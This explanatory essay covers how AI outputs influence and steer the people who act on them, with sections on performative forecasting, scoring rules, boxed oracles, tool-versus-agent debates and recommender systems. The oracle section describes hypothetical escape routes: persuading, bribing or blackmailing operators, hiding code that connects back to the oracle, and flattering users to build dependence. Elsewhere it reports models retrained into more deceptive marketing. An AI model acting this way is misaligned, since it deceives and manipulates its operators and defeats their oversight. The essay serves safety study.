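# How AI outputs steer the people who act on them, and which designs limit it

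## How an AI's answer changes the world through the person who reads it

Some AI systems act directly, by sending emails, placing orders or driving cars. Others only produce answers, such as forecasts, diagnoses or rankings. These answers still affect the world when someone reads them and makes decisions based on them. The *operator* is the person or group who reads the output and decides what to do. The *human channel* is the causal path from the output, through the operator's beliefs and decisions, to events in the world.

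An AI's influence through its readers matters for AI safety because developers train and choose AI systems by measured results. If those results depend on what the reader does, training can come to favour answers because of how they make the reader act. The size of this effect depends on what developers measure and where the measurement feeds back into the system.

### One answer, followed to its end

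Suppose a fund manager asks an AI system on Monday whether a manufacturer's shares will close higher on Friday, and the system gives a 70% chance. She had thought the odds were about even. She now thinks a rise is fairly likely, though she discounts the figure a little because the system was wrong last month. She buys 400,000 shares that she would not otherwise have bought. Her order pushes the price up slightly, two other trading desks notice the volume and buy too, and the shares close higher on Friday. A log that compares the forecast with the closing price records a success, but it doesn't show how much of the rise the forecast helped to cause.

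Any link in this chain can be weak. An output's effect on belief depends on more than the number shown. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) examined the detail and confidence of AI answers and found that badly calibrated confidence can shift users' convictions as well as their trust.

Finance offers unusually good evidence about the whole chain from an AI's answer to its effect on the world, because ChatGPT sometimes stops working during trading hours. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that trading volume in US shares fell significantly during eight large outages between February and August 2023. The drop was roughly 10% of average volume, as Chong reports in *Generative AI and the stock market*. It appeared only about half an hour into an outage, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to digest information rather than to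 place orders. The larger drop for companies with news that day also suggests this. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) compared each five-minute interval during 21 outages in 2023 and 2024 with the same clock time on the previous five trading days, and found that trading by retail investors, meaning private individuals, fell by 5.6%.

He also found that outages made investors' opinions about a given share diverge more. During outages, the largest common factor explained 11.4% of the variation in short-term returns across the market, compared with 17.0% in normal periods. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) similarly reports that retail trades began to line up with AI-generated sentiment almost as soon as ChatGPT came out, and that the alignment fell away during outages. A widely read source can therefore coordinate people who have never met.

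It is less clear whether this is good for markets. Cheng and colleagues found that AI-assisted trading makes prices more informative in the long run, while a study by He found that sellers collectively overreact and that the overreaction later reverses. Neither study's data included what users typed or what ChatGPT replied, so any link between a particular answer and a particular trade remains an inference.

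### Influence and steering

These results show that ChatGPT's answers had influence, but they could have occurred without anyone choosing those answers for their effect on share prices. People consult advisers for this influence, because advice is useful only if it could change a decision.

*Steering* is narrower: it is influence on a decision that exists because the output was selected for its effect. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the adviser would still have answered 70% if the process that shaped it had not taken the manager's reaction into account. If so, the adviser has merely informed her. The adviser has steered her if the process favoured 70% over an equally available 55% because 70% gets her to buy, and her buying improves the adviser's results. The two answers may be identical, so one has to know how the output was selected, which reading it cannot reveal.

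Steering in this sense need not be false, hidden or harmful, so it covers more than manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe manipulation along four axes (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) and treat covertness as one way to tell it from persuasion. Some effects on people are welcome, as in an example from Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, where a driver brakes in response to a collision alarm and so prevents the crash it predicted. They also caution that removing a system's incentive to change people's preferences is different from giving it an incentive to *keep* them fixed, which would work against changes that come from good arguments or new evidence.

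### Where selection can enter

*Optimisation pressure* is the extent to which a process favours outputs because of some measured result. It enters most obviously through the training signal. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that retrains forecasting models every day on the outcomes of their own forecasts. At eight in the evening, a language model receives a batch of questions due to resolve the next day, searches the web and gives a probability for each. Twenty-four and a half hours later, the system looks up what happened, computes a reward from the forecast and the outcome, and updates the model. All three models trained this way became more accurate and better calibrated.

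That loop doesn't include a reader, and many of the questions would be safe even if it did. One example is whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall between 84 and 85°F on a given day, which no reader can do much to change. But if the fund manager is in the loop and the questions are about shares she trades, the same procedure rewards any forecast that comes true, including those that her own orders helped bring about. Training on people's reactions raises a related problem. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that common training methods can reward a system for changing what its users want, and that the length of time over which the system collects reward affects which kinds of influence are rewarded.

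Selection can also happen inside the model while it answers. Suppose the adviser drafts twenty versions of its note, estimates how well each would score, and releases the best. If the estimate accounts for how the manager will react, the adviser is choosing drafts by their effect on her, even without retraining. Carroll, Chan and colleagues reserve the word "intent" for roughly this case, in which a system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. They make no claim about minds, and they admit that the test is hard to apply to language models, whose model of the world is implicit and hard to inspect.

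Even if a developer avoids both of these, its customers may still do the selecting. A fund that tries five advisers for a quarter and renews the most profitable one is selecting by results, regardless of how the adviser achieved them. The CFA Institute, the professional body for investment analysts, points out that when many models trade on the same false signal, their trades can move prices and make the signal look valid for a time. A buyer who judges by track record will keep such models. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that AI firms face a similar pull as their user base grows, because cues of trustworthiness earn them more than trustworthiness itself.

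*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) simulated this kind of market with two small open models, Qwen and Llama, which wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated audience members chose between pairs of messages, and the researchers retrained each model on the messages that the majority preferred. In sales, the retrained Llama's pitches beat the original model's about 6 percentage points more often than chance, and the share that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.41% or 2.60%, depending on the training method. The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.66% to as much as 4.79%, but in Llama's posts it fell. The paper's headline result pairs 6.3% more sales with 14% more deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods, so the two are less closely linked than the pairing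 suggests. The persuasive gain carried over to people, who preferred the retrained Llama's product description in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

### Incentives that exist and incentives a system has learned to use

Developers usually train several versions of a model and keep the best, and this selection can change what a system learns. Krueger and colleagues demonstrated this with a deliberately simple problem that involves no people. A predictor repeatedly guesses two random numbers that both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But guessing above 0.5 for one of them makes the other less variable in the next round. The high guess is less accurate on average in the current round but makes later rounds easier.

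An ordinary learner, which adjusts itself to reduce its current error, settled on guessing zero and ignored how its guesses affected later error. The researchers then added an outer loop that trains several learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Although the measure of error stayed the same, learners often drifted towards the high guess, because those that happened to make it had lower error later and so survived to be copied.

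An *incentive* here is a way of behaving that would raise the system's score, whether or not the system has learned to use it. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* when the behaviour would improve performance, *revealed* when the learner would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* when the learner actually behaves that way. In their toy problem the incentive was present throughout, but only the outer loop revealed it. For the share adviser, an incentive to persuade the manager to make trades that confirm its forecasts may be present from the first day. Training that corrects each forecast in isolation does not reveal this incentive, but it may be revealed once the vendor starts keeping whichever version had the best year.

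A model may not act on an incentive even when one has been identified. Carroll, Chan and colleagues list several reasons: too little data or training, too small a model, or a learning process that settles on a merely adequate strategy. A model can also pick up manipulative habits by imitating human text, even when its score doesn't reward them. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) argues from an engineer's perspective that an incentive affects behaviour only if it enters the agent's decision problem. An incentive identified on paper is therefore a reason to test the system. If the test finds no manipulation, that result applies only to the training set-up used, and it may no longer hold after the training procedure changes.

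### Drawing the adviser as a diagram

The standard tool for finding incentives on paper is the *causal influence diagram*, a graph showing what a system decides, what its score depends on, and the causal paths between them. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a set of nodes joined by arrows that never loop back. Decision nodes stand for the system's choices, utility nodes for its score, and other nodes for anything else of interest. An arrow means that one thing causally affects another, and an arrow into a decision node shows what information the system has when it decides. The tool is still in use. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes applications to honesty, manipulation and tampering with rewards, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states its problem in the same language.

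For the share adviser, the decision node is the forecast and the utility node is the score. Market data has an arrow into the forecast, because the system sees it, and another into the closing price. The forecast and the closing price both have arrows into the score, which compares them. The human channel supplies the rest:

forecast → manager's belief → trade → closing price → score

In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) say that a system has a *control incentive*, a reason to influence a variable, when doing so is both useful and possible. Their example is a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online in the hope of better test results. The decision affects attendance, which affects the results, so there is a control incentive on attendance. Student illness also affects the results, but there is no control incentive on it because the lecturer's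 decision cannot affect it.

The exact definition relies on a slightly odd thought experiment. Leave the adviser's forecast at 70% everywhere else, including in the scoring, but give the manager the belief she would have had after reading 90%. Does the expected score change? If U is the score, X the manager's belief and d the alternative forecast, the condition is

E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U],

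given what the system knew when it made the forecast. Carey and colleagues say that a control incentive exists if, for every best possible way of choosing forecasts, some situation and some alternative d satisfy this.

A causal diagram can give a first answer without any calculation. Carey and colleagues proved that a diagram allows a control incentive on X exactly when it contains a directed path from the decision to the score that passes through X. Here, the test is whether a causal path runs from the system's decision through the operator to its score. The share adviser has such a path. An adviser that forecasts the temperature in Dallas does not. Its readers may cancel a picnic, but that affects neither the temperature nor the score, so the adviser influences them without having a control incentive over them. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using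 Causal Influence Diagrams*, applied a similar analysis to question-answering systems in general.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues describe the test's limits. A path shows that an incentive is possible for some set of numbers behind the arrows, but does not show how strong the incentive is. The diagram for a manager of a tiny fund who trades shares in a giant company is the same as for one whose orders move the market. Whoever draws the diagram must also already know the causal relationships, and those that change over time are hard to represent in it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues add that it is often unclear what should count as a node, since a person's beliefs and preferences do not separate neatly.

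### Paying for honest forecasts

The last arrow in the adviser's diagram leads into the score, and the scoring formula determines whether honest reporting scores best. Suppose the score were the probability that the adviser had given to whatever happened. If an event had a true chance of 0.7, reporting 0.7 would score 0.58 on average and reporting 1.0 would score 0.70, so the adviser would do better by exaggerating. Under a *proper scoring rule*, no report scores better on average than an honest one. The rule is *strictly* proper if every other report scores worse on average.

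Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use the quadratic score as a standard example. It takes twice the probability given to the outcome that occurred and subtracts the sum of the squares of all the probabilities in the forecast. For a report of 0.7 that the shares will rise, the sum of squares is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. The adviser earns 1.4 − 0.58 = 0.82 if they rise and 0.6 − 0.58 = 0.02 if they do not. When the true chance is 0.7, the average is 0.7 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.58. Other reports do worse:

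| Reported chance of a rise | Score if the shares rise | Score if they do not | Average when the true chance is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | −0.62 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

Reporting 0.9 instead of 0.7 gains a little when the shares rise and loses a lot when they do not. The average equals 0.58 minus twice the squared distance between the report and 0.7, so any departure from the truth lowers the average, and doubling the distance quadruples the loss.

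Developers already train language models this way. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) rewarded a 14-billion-parameter model with the negative Brier score, −(p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. This is the quadratic score on a different scale. In one version of the training, an unreadable answer received −0.25, the same as a forecast of 0.5. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that such scores reward good probability estimates rather than confidence, but warns that rewarding a model on a single outcome can encourage reasoning that rationalises what happened.

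All the arithmetic above keeps the true chance at 0.7 whatever the adviser reports, so it assumes that the forecast does not affect the event. In the adviser's diagram, this means deleting the path through the manager. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) observes that the literature on honest forecasting largely depends on this assumption. Oesterheld and colleagues point to the stock market as a place where it can fail. The consequences for honesty belong with the discussion of published forecasts.

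## The boxed oracle that may only answer questions

An *oracle* is an AI system restricted to answering questions. The share adviser is a modest example, but the idea came from people thinking about a far more capable machine that reasons better than its builders and may pursue goals they never intended. The builders would run it on a computer with no network connection and no equipment under its control, so that its answers would be its only effect on the world. Writers on AI safety call this *boxing*.

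In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Much of the difficulty is that an oracle can affect the world through the people who read its answers. A box can block every other route, but it has to leave this one open because the oracle is useless if nobody reads its answers.

### Ways out through the reader

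A question-answering machine could have a use for getting out of its box if training rewards it for the number of questions it answers correctly. More computing power, easier questions, or operators who never switch it off would all raise that number, so all three are incentives in the sense introduced earlier.

Persuasion is the simplest way for an oracle to exploit its operators. Armstrong and colleagues consider an oracle that feigns benevolence, or that bribes or blackmails someone into giving it more control. A very capable oracle could offer valuable bribes, such as a treatment for an operator's sick child. In a few informal role-playing games, a person playing the oracle persuaded a person playing the gatekeeper to let it out. But the players kept the conversations secret, and a handful of uncontrolled games between humans is weak evidence of how often a machine would succeed.

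An answer can also benefit the oracle without persuading anyone to let it out of the box. Suppose the operators ask for software to schedule a hospital's operating theatres. The program they receive schedules well, but it also contains code that nobody understands, which opens a connection to the oracle's computer. An oracle could also benefit without escaping at all. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen lists two possibilities from Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*: an oracle could manipulate its users into asking easy questions, or its answers could make the world simpler and therefore easier to predict.

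People can also come to depend on an oracle that never deceives them, and this happens faster when its answers are good. If a finance ministry had followed an oracle's advice for ten years and let its own forecasters go, officials would find it hard to switch the oracle off even if they had begun to distrust it.

### The precautions and what they are worth

Armstrong and colleagues recommend physically isolating the oracle in every case. They don't think isolation is enough, because containing a possibly hostile system is easier than talking to it safely.

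Further layers therefore narrow the conversation. Restricting the oracle to text removes voice and images as means of persuasion, though text can still persuade. A later proposal allows only a short list of possible answers. Erasing the oracle's memory after each question, or each batch of related questions, makes it harder for the system to carry out long plans or build a relationship with one operator. Armstrong and colleagues consider erasing the memory simple and worthwhile. But it does nothing against manipulation within a single answer, and operators will be tempted to turn it off to avoid explaining everything again.

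Operators could also limit what the oracle knows. A system that has never learned about human psychology would have more trouble exploiting it, but it would be less useful, and the questions would still reveal a good deal about the people asking them. Armstrong and colleagues are especially wary of relying on a simulated world to keep the system ignorant of the real one. Operators could use several oracles to check one another, but similar systems may arrive at the same plan without communicating.

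The remaining layer concerns the system's goals. If its score depended only on events inside the box, or within a short period, it would gain nothing from what operators did afterwards. Armstrong and colleagues found this approach promising but undeveloped, because nobody knew how to code such limits precisely enough. A similar later design rewards an oracle only when nobody reads its answer.

### When it pays to make a user dependent

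Fourteen years later, Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, put dependence into a mathematical model, which makes it possible to ask how short a memory has to be. The model tracks a person's reliance, ε. In each round the person does what the advice directs with probability ε, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Reliance then changes as follows:

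ε next round = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly the latest message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. Because of the factor (1 − ε), each message adds less as reliance grows.

The oracle's reward is the user's approval. In each round it can give the most helpful answer, which builds no reliance, or a slightly less helpful one that builds reliance, perhaps by flattering the user. The second kind lowers approval in that round but raises it in later ones, because Oberman assumes that people who already defer to an adviser second-guess it less and rate the same answer higher.

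In the worked example, a reliance-building message costs 0.1 points of approval and closes 1% of the remaining gap. Full reliance would add one point of approval per round, each round counts 5% less than the one before, and reliance does not fade. Starting from zero, the first such message therefore adds 0.01 points to every later round. With 14 rounds to come, the discounted total is

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) ≈ 0.097,

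which is less than the 0.1 it cost. With 15 rounds to come, the total is about 0.102. So if the operators wipe the oracle's influence every 15 rounds, the best strategy never includes building reliance, and if they wait for 16 rounds, it does. With no wipe at all, the best strategy is to build reliance for 64 rounds, until the person follows the advice about 47% of the time, and then simply to answer.

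The structure is more informative than the numbers 15 and 16, which come from the chosen values and are no guide to real products. A safety check that tests whether any single message could shift behaviour by more than the current level of reliance will pass every message, even as that level climbs. A fixed cap on reliance limits how much control the person can lose from then on, but it cannot undo decisions already made on the oracle's advice. The oracle may also still gain by building reliance up to the cap. Short sessions remove the incentive to build reliance, but a user who already trusts the oracle at the start remains easy to influence. Neither measure restores skills lost through disuse. Oberman's example is a driver who has followed turn-by-turn directions for a year and can no longer find the route alone.

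The model is not backed by data, and the person it describes is simpler than a real one. A driver told to turn left may infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Oberman leaves this response out, although much of the value of advice comes from using it to form one's own plan.

### Tools instead of oracles

A different proposal was to avoid building a system with goals. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, his 2012 assessment of a charity that worked on giving powerful AI safe goals. He proposed Google Maps as the model. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver can take it, change the settings or ignore it.

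Karnofsky distinguished a *tool* from an *agent* by what each does after calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the data it has. An agent carries out that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for a person, including the action's likely consequences and other options that scored well. Programmers can choose either design wherever they can separate the calculation from the step that follows it.

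He distinguished a tool from a boxed oracle. The oracles he had read about were either trapped AIs with hostile goals or AIs carefully designed with the goal of answering helpfully. A tool would have no overall goal, so he saw no reason to expect trickery in what it displayed. He also thought tools should be the default picture of advanced AI, because nearly all software already worked this way.

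Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the charity, replied that writing the tool's summary is far harder than it sounds. A chess program's full reason for moving a pawn is a tree of billions of positions. If an AI system proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check the claim. The system must therefore choose what to tell them, and any rule for choosing among explanations has to refer to what the reader will understand or do. If the rule favours explanations that lead to good outcomes, the system may choose a false one that works.

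Rewarding accurate predictions is also risky, because a prediction can cause the outcome it describes. *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* includes an example from the debate in which a medical system reports that a patient will soon die in terrible pain. Horrified, the patient takes his own life, and the report comes true. One reply in the same discussion was that a real tool would choose its answer separately from how it presents that answer, so it would never select a presentation to make the answer true.

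That is a sensible requirement, and in the terms used here it means not steering. But whether a tool meets it depends on how developers train the tool. If they score summaries by what readers do next, the tool has the same incentives as an oracle, even though it only displays options. Karnofsky's argument is strongest for software like the route-finder he described, where programmers wrote the scoring and the display as separate pieces of code.

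Yudkowsky also doubted that tools were the natural default. Cars adjust their fuel mix without the driver's approval, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. People notice the software that makes suggestions because they see its output.

### The pull towards systems that act

Branwen turned this last point into a general argument that competition favours agents. Part of the argument is economic: a person who approves each step becomes the slowest part of the process, and the approval takes up a larger share of the total time as everything else speeds up. Suppose an AI system takes nine minutes to prepare a trade and the fund manager takes one minute to approve it. If the system becomes ten times faster, the whole process takes 1.9 minutes, and approval takes more than half of that. Even an infinitely fast system would save only another 0.9 minutes, so the next large gain comes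 from removing the approval.

Human checking may also come to add little. Branwen describes how this happened in chess played by teams of humans and programs. At first, strong players chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they picked among its suggestions. By about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

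The other part concerns intelligence. A system that learns to act can also learn which data to examine, how long to think and when to use outside software, all of which improve its answers. Branwen adds that an agent can always limit itself to giving answers, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool. This assumes that the agent has learned when to refrain from acting, and it compares only performance, whereas Karnofsky's claim was about safety.

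*Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* treats Karnofsky's default picture as a fairly concrete forecast. That forecast has failed as of 2026, since the leading models are widely used as agents. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?* says AI companies build agents because users want them and it makes business sense, which is close to Branwen's economic argument.

The way developers got there didn't fully match either side's view. Language models gained much of their ability by learning to predict text, which looks more like building a tool than training an agent, and developers then adapted them to act. Branwen admits to having thought the idea that a tool could contain a dangerous planner was mostly theoretical, until GPT-3, a model trained only to predict text, turned out to be good at imitating agents. Starting with something like a tool therefore did little to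 keep it from becoming an agent.

None of this refutes the claim that a system is safer when people make the decisions. AI outputs can also still influence what people do. When an agent asks an operator for permission to delete a database, for example, the wording of its request can affect the reply.

### When the owner opens the box

Even if the confinement were perfect, with no hidden code and no message that could manipulate anyone, the owners could still choose to undo it, most simply by following every answer. Suppose checking an answer costs a company $200, and one answer in a hundred contains a mistake that would cost it $10,000. Checking saves $100 per answer on average, half of what it costs, so the company does better by approving everything, and its staff then carry out whatever the system recommends. Checking would be worthwhile overall if the rare mistake would cost outsiders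 $10 million, but those losses may not appear in the company's accounts.

Owners may also release the system. An answer-only AI that designs excellent trading strategies would earn them more if it could place the trades, especially once a rival's AI does. Karnofsky considered this "race for power" and replied that a programmer reckless enough to release a powerful agent would be unlikely to give it carefully designed goals first. He thought security was needed to stop people from launching such systems. This is a fair answer to the charity he was criticising, but it means he concedes that a tool's safety depends on something outside its design, because someone has to keep the owners from changing the second step.

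### Dependence across a whole society

The same pressure applies to every firm and government at once. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of society this way even if no AI system ever tries to seize it. They reason that economies and states serve people partly because they need them. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of national output, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. They think this everyday need for people may steer these institutions even more than visible means such as voting and boycotts.

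AI could remove companies' and states' need for people. Companies that keep strict human oversight would lose business to those that let AI systems choose their investments and suppliers. People would lose power as consumers as their wages shrank, and a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Each change would make the others harder to resist, because companies that profited from replacing people could use the money to influence politics and culture.

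Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may live well but have little say in what the economy produces. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to afford land, energy and other necessities. Much of this concerns AI systems that do the work themselves, not just those that give people answers. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) connects it to advice by suggesting that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with fully autonomous systems. If those teams win business while their output moves away from what people value, people could gradually lose control even with a person still nominally in charge. The paper also cautions that deferring to an AI is not a problem in itself, just as relying on a good doctor isn't.

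Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account leaves out how people respond. The account includes only feedback loops that make matters worse. People have often resisted, from the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812 to the screenwriters who went on strike over AI in 2023. Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global and uniform, since the European Union, China and the United States have different laws and different ways of absorbing job losses.

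Another objection is that even if most people lost influence, some probably would not. If AI systems reliably do what their owners ask, power would concentrate among those owners, who could keep everyone else alive at little cost. That would be a problem of concentrated human power, which requires different remedies.

Jedlička's examples weaken the case that disempowerment is inevitable, though he grants that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. His point about differences between countries seems stronger, because a country that kept people in important roles could show others it was possible, if it wasn't outcompeted first. Timing matters most for resistance. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and tax revolts because governments need the money. If AI gradually removes both needs, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, people would have to resist while their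 labour and taxes still counted.

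## Recommender systems that change the tastes they predict

A recommender system chooses the videos, posts or products people see. Like a boxed oracle, it affects the world through the people who act on its outputs. The oracle's operators know that its answers might be dangerous, but people who use a recommender rarely think of it as giving advice. The recommender shows each person the items it predicts they are most likely to click, and learns from what they do next.

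Suppose a news app has equal numbers of football fans and other readers. Its recommender correctly predicts 90% of the fans' clicks and 50% of everyone else's, for an overall accuracy of 70%. The developers want it to learn more about the other readers, and reaching 60% for them would raise overall accuracy to 75%. But if those readers stopped using the app, accuracy would rise to 90% without the recommender having learned anything. Accuracy would also rise to 90% if they stayed but began to click like football fans.

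Krueger and colleagues call this *auto-induced distributional shift*, a change in the data a system receives that the system itself caused. Driving readers away changes who is in the data, and turning readers into football fans changes what a given reader will click. Accuracy rises in both cases, so developers who look only at accuracy cannot tell whether the recommender has learned about its readers or changed them. Similar problems can arise when developers train language models on users' ratings, or when a published forecast affects the event it describes.

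### Why the worse guess wins

This 2020 paper was early work on which training methods lead a system to exploit such changes. Its test for ordinary prediction is the two-number guessing problem from the first section, with numbers A and B that both average zero. B always has a variance of 1. A has a variance of σ², unless the predictor's previous guess for B was above 0.5, which makes A exactly zero.

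The score is the squared error. For a number that averages zero and has variance v, a guess of g has an average squared error of v + g². Guessing zero for both numbers therefore costs σ² + 1 in every round. A predictor that always guesses zero for A and just above 0.5 for B pays about 1 + 0.25 for B and nothing for A. The high guess is cheaper over time when

1.25 < σ² + 1, that is, when σ² > 0.25.

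If σ² is 1, for example, the average cost per round falls from 2 to about 1.25.

Ordinary learners almost always passed the test by guessing zero, because correcting each error as it occurs pulls the guess for B back down.

Many learners failed once Krueger and colleagues added the outer loop. The loop ranks learners by their error in the last round of each interval, when A is easy to predict for a learner that has been guessing high for B. It then copies the best learners' current guesses, along with settings such as how fast they learn. This selection is enough to favour high guesses for B, even if no learner works out that they reduce its later error on A.

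Failures became more common with larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusual learner for the loop to copy. Shorter intervals had the same effect because they gave the loop more chances to select.

### Short-sighted training that doesn't stay short-sighted

*Myopic training* rewards a system only for the immediate result of each output, so it should remove any incentive to make people more predictable later. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating earns the agent half a point less than defecting in the current round but adds one point to the next. Always cooperating averages zero points a round and always defecting averages minus half a point, but an agent trained only on the current round's reward should still defect.

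With the outer loop, agents often learned to cooperate, even when the loop compared them after every round rather than over a longer period. The likely explanation is that an agent cooperating now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it is already collecting the reward for that earlier move when the loop ranks it.

Two further experiments separated this correlation from the effect of a longer time horizon. A different outer loop, which trained on total reward over each interval, produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one round. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, produced mostly cooperative agents in 10 of 30 runs without an outer loop. These agents usually repeated their last move, so they cooperated mostly in rounds that followed cooperation, which made cooperating look better than it was. This happened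 only when the researchers gave the agents a particular artificial starting memory and first state. Even so, it shows that a developer can reward only the present round and still get a system that acts as if it were planning ahead.

### Rotating the learners

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*, which runs several copies of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy after each round. A learner that guesses high for B then leaves the next learner in that copy with an A that is easy to predict, so it gains no advantage when the outer loop ranks the learners.

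In both small tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary learners. The main exception was a population of ten agents ranked after every round, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The researchers then built a simulated news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. In each round, a reader arrives, the recommender puts one article at the top of the page, and the reader clicks on an article. Readers who like the top article become more likely to return, and those who dislike it become less likely to. Each top article also makes readers of that type a little more interested in its topic. The recommender learns from the clicks and is scored on how accurately it predicts them.

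Each of the twenty recommenders had its own copy of this service. With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, but readers' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of readers also changed faster. After a few hundred rounds, a service typically had only one type of reader left. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of predictions that alter their own data, describes a similar process in which a group that shrinks in each round of training can eventually disappear from the data.

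The outer loop might have caused more change simply because it produced better recommenders, so Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders at the same accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders trained with the loop changed their readers more than those trained without it. Below 60%, they changed readers less, perhaps because only fairly strong predictors could exploit their effect on readers.

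Context swapping did not noticeably reduce these changes. Each copy of the service had developed its own readership, so recommenders moved between copies kept making predictions that did not fit the users there. Without the outer loop, swapping mainly slowed learning. The method also assumes that the copies do not influence one another, which would be hard to arrange on a social network where users talk to each other.

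The simulation is not evidence of how much real recommenders change people, because its designers wrote the changes into the rules. The results also depended on the mix of readers changing faster than the readers' interests did. A narrower finding should carry over to real systems, which is that adding selection among recommenders can increase a change that was already possible.

### How much power a platform has

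Real platforms routinely compare recommenders with A/B tests, which show different versions to randomly chosen groups of users, and can keep the version that performs best. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week Netflix experiment that made certain kinds of title more prominent for eight groups of about a million users each. The changes in what people saw were comparable to those in the company's routine tests.

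Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, treat A/B testing as different in kind from training on past data. Training on past data takes users' behaviour as given. An A/B test measures results after each version has affected its users, so it can favour a version that makes them more predictable or more profitable. How much a platform can gain this way depends on how far it can move people, which they call its *performative power*:

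P = the largest value, over every action f open to the platform, of the average over users u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is the current value of whatever the investigator wants to measure about a user, z_f(u) is what that value would be if the platform took action f, and dist is the distance between them. Suppose z is the number of hours a week that someone spends watching conspiracy videos. If the most powerful change the platform could make to its ranking would change that number by two hours for half of its users and leave the rest unaffected, the platform's performative power is one hour. The direction of the change doesn't matter. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) applies the same measure to a traffic service, to assess how far it could alter traffic by changing the predictions it publishes.

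P is the largest effect that any single action available to the platform could have, so the effect of any one of those actions is a lower bound on P. An investigator can estimate P without knowing the platform's goals or how its algorithm works.

Hardt and colleagues also proved a limit on what a platform gains by moving its users:

loss after training on past data ≤ lowest loss achievable by any model, counting its effect on users + 4LP

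L is the most the prediction loss can change per unit of change in the data. If P is close to zero, a platform might as well train on past data, because steering its users would bring almost no benefit. A large P makes a large gain possible but doesn't guarantee one.

In a simplified model of a market, a single firm has the most power when it personalises decisions to each user, and competition between two firms offering interchangeable services can reduce that power to zero. The people in the model deliberately change something about themselves to get a better result, as a video-maker might shorten clips to rank higher. The model fits less well for viewers whose tastes change without their noticing, and who may therefore have no reason to switch to a competitor.

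P measures only how much influence a firm could have over people, though Hardt and colleagues describe this as an ability to "steer" them. The platform is steering people in the narrower sense used here if its training or testing selects recommendations for their effect on users.

### Changing the order of search results

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results. The case depended partly on how strongly a result's position affects clicks. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured that effect without Google's cooperation, with a browser extension that rearranged the page before the user saw it.

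For each search, the extension randomly chose one of seven arrangements. One was the ordinary page, three swapped two of the top three results, one hid shopping boxes, one hid both shopping boxes and advertisements, and one combined hiding with a swap. The process took about 40 milliseconds, and users in an initial trial gave no sign of noticing. Between September 2023 and January 2024, the extension recorded 56,971 clicks by 85 people, nearly all of them on Google.

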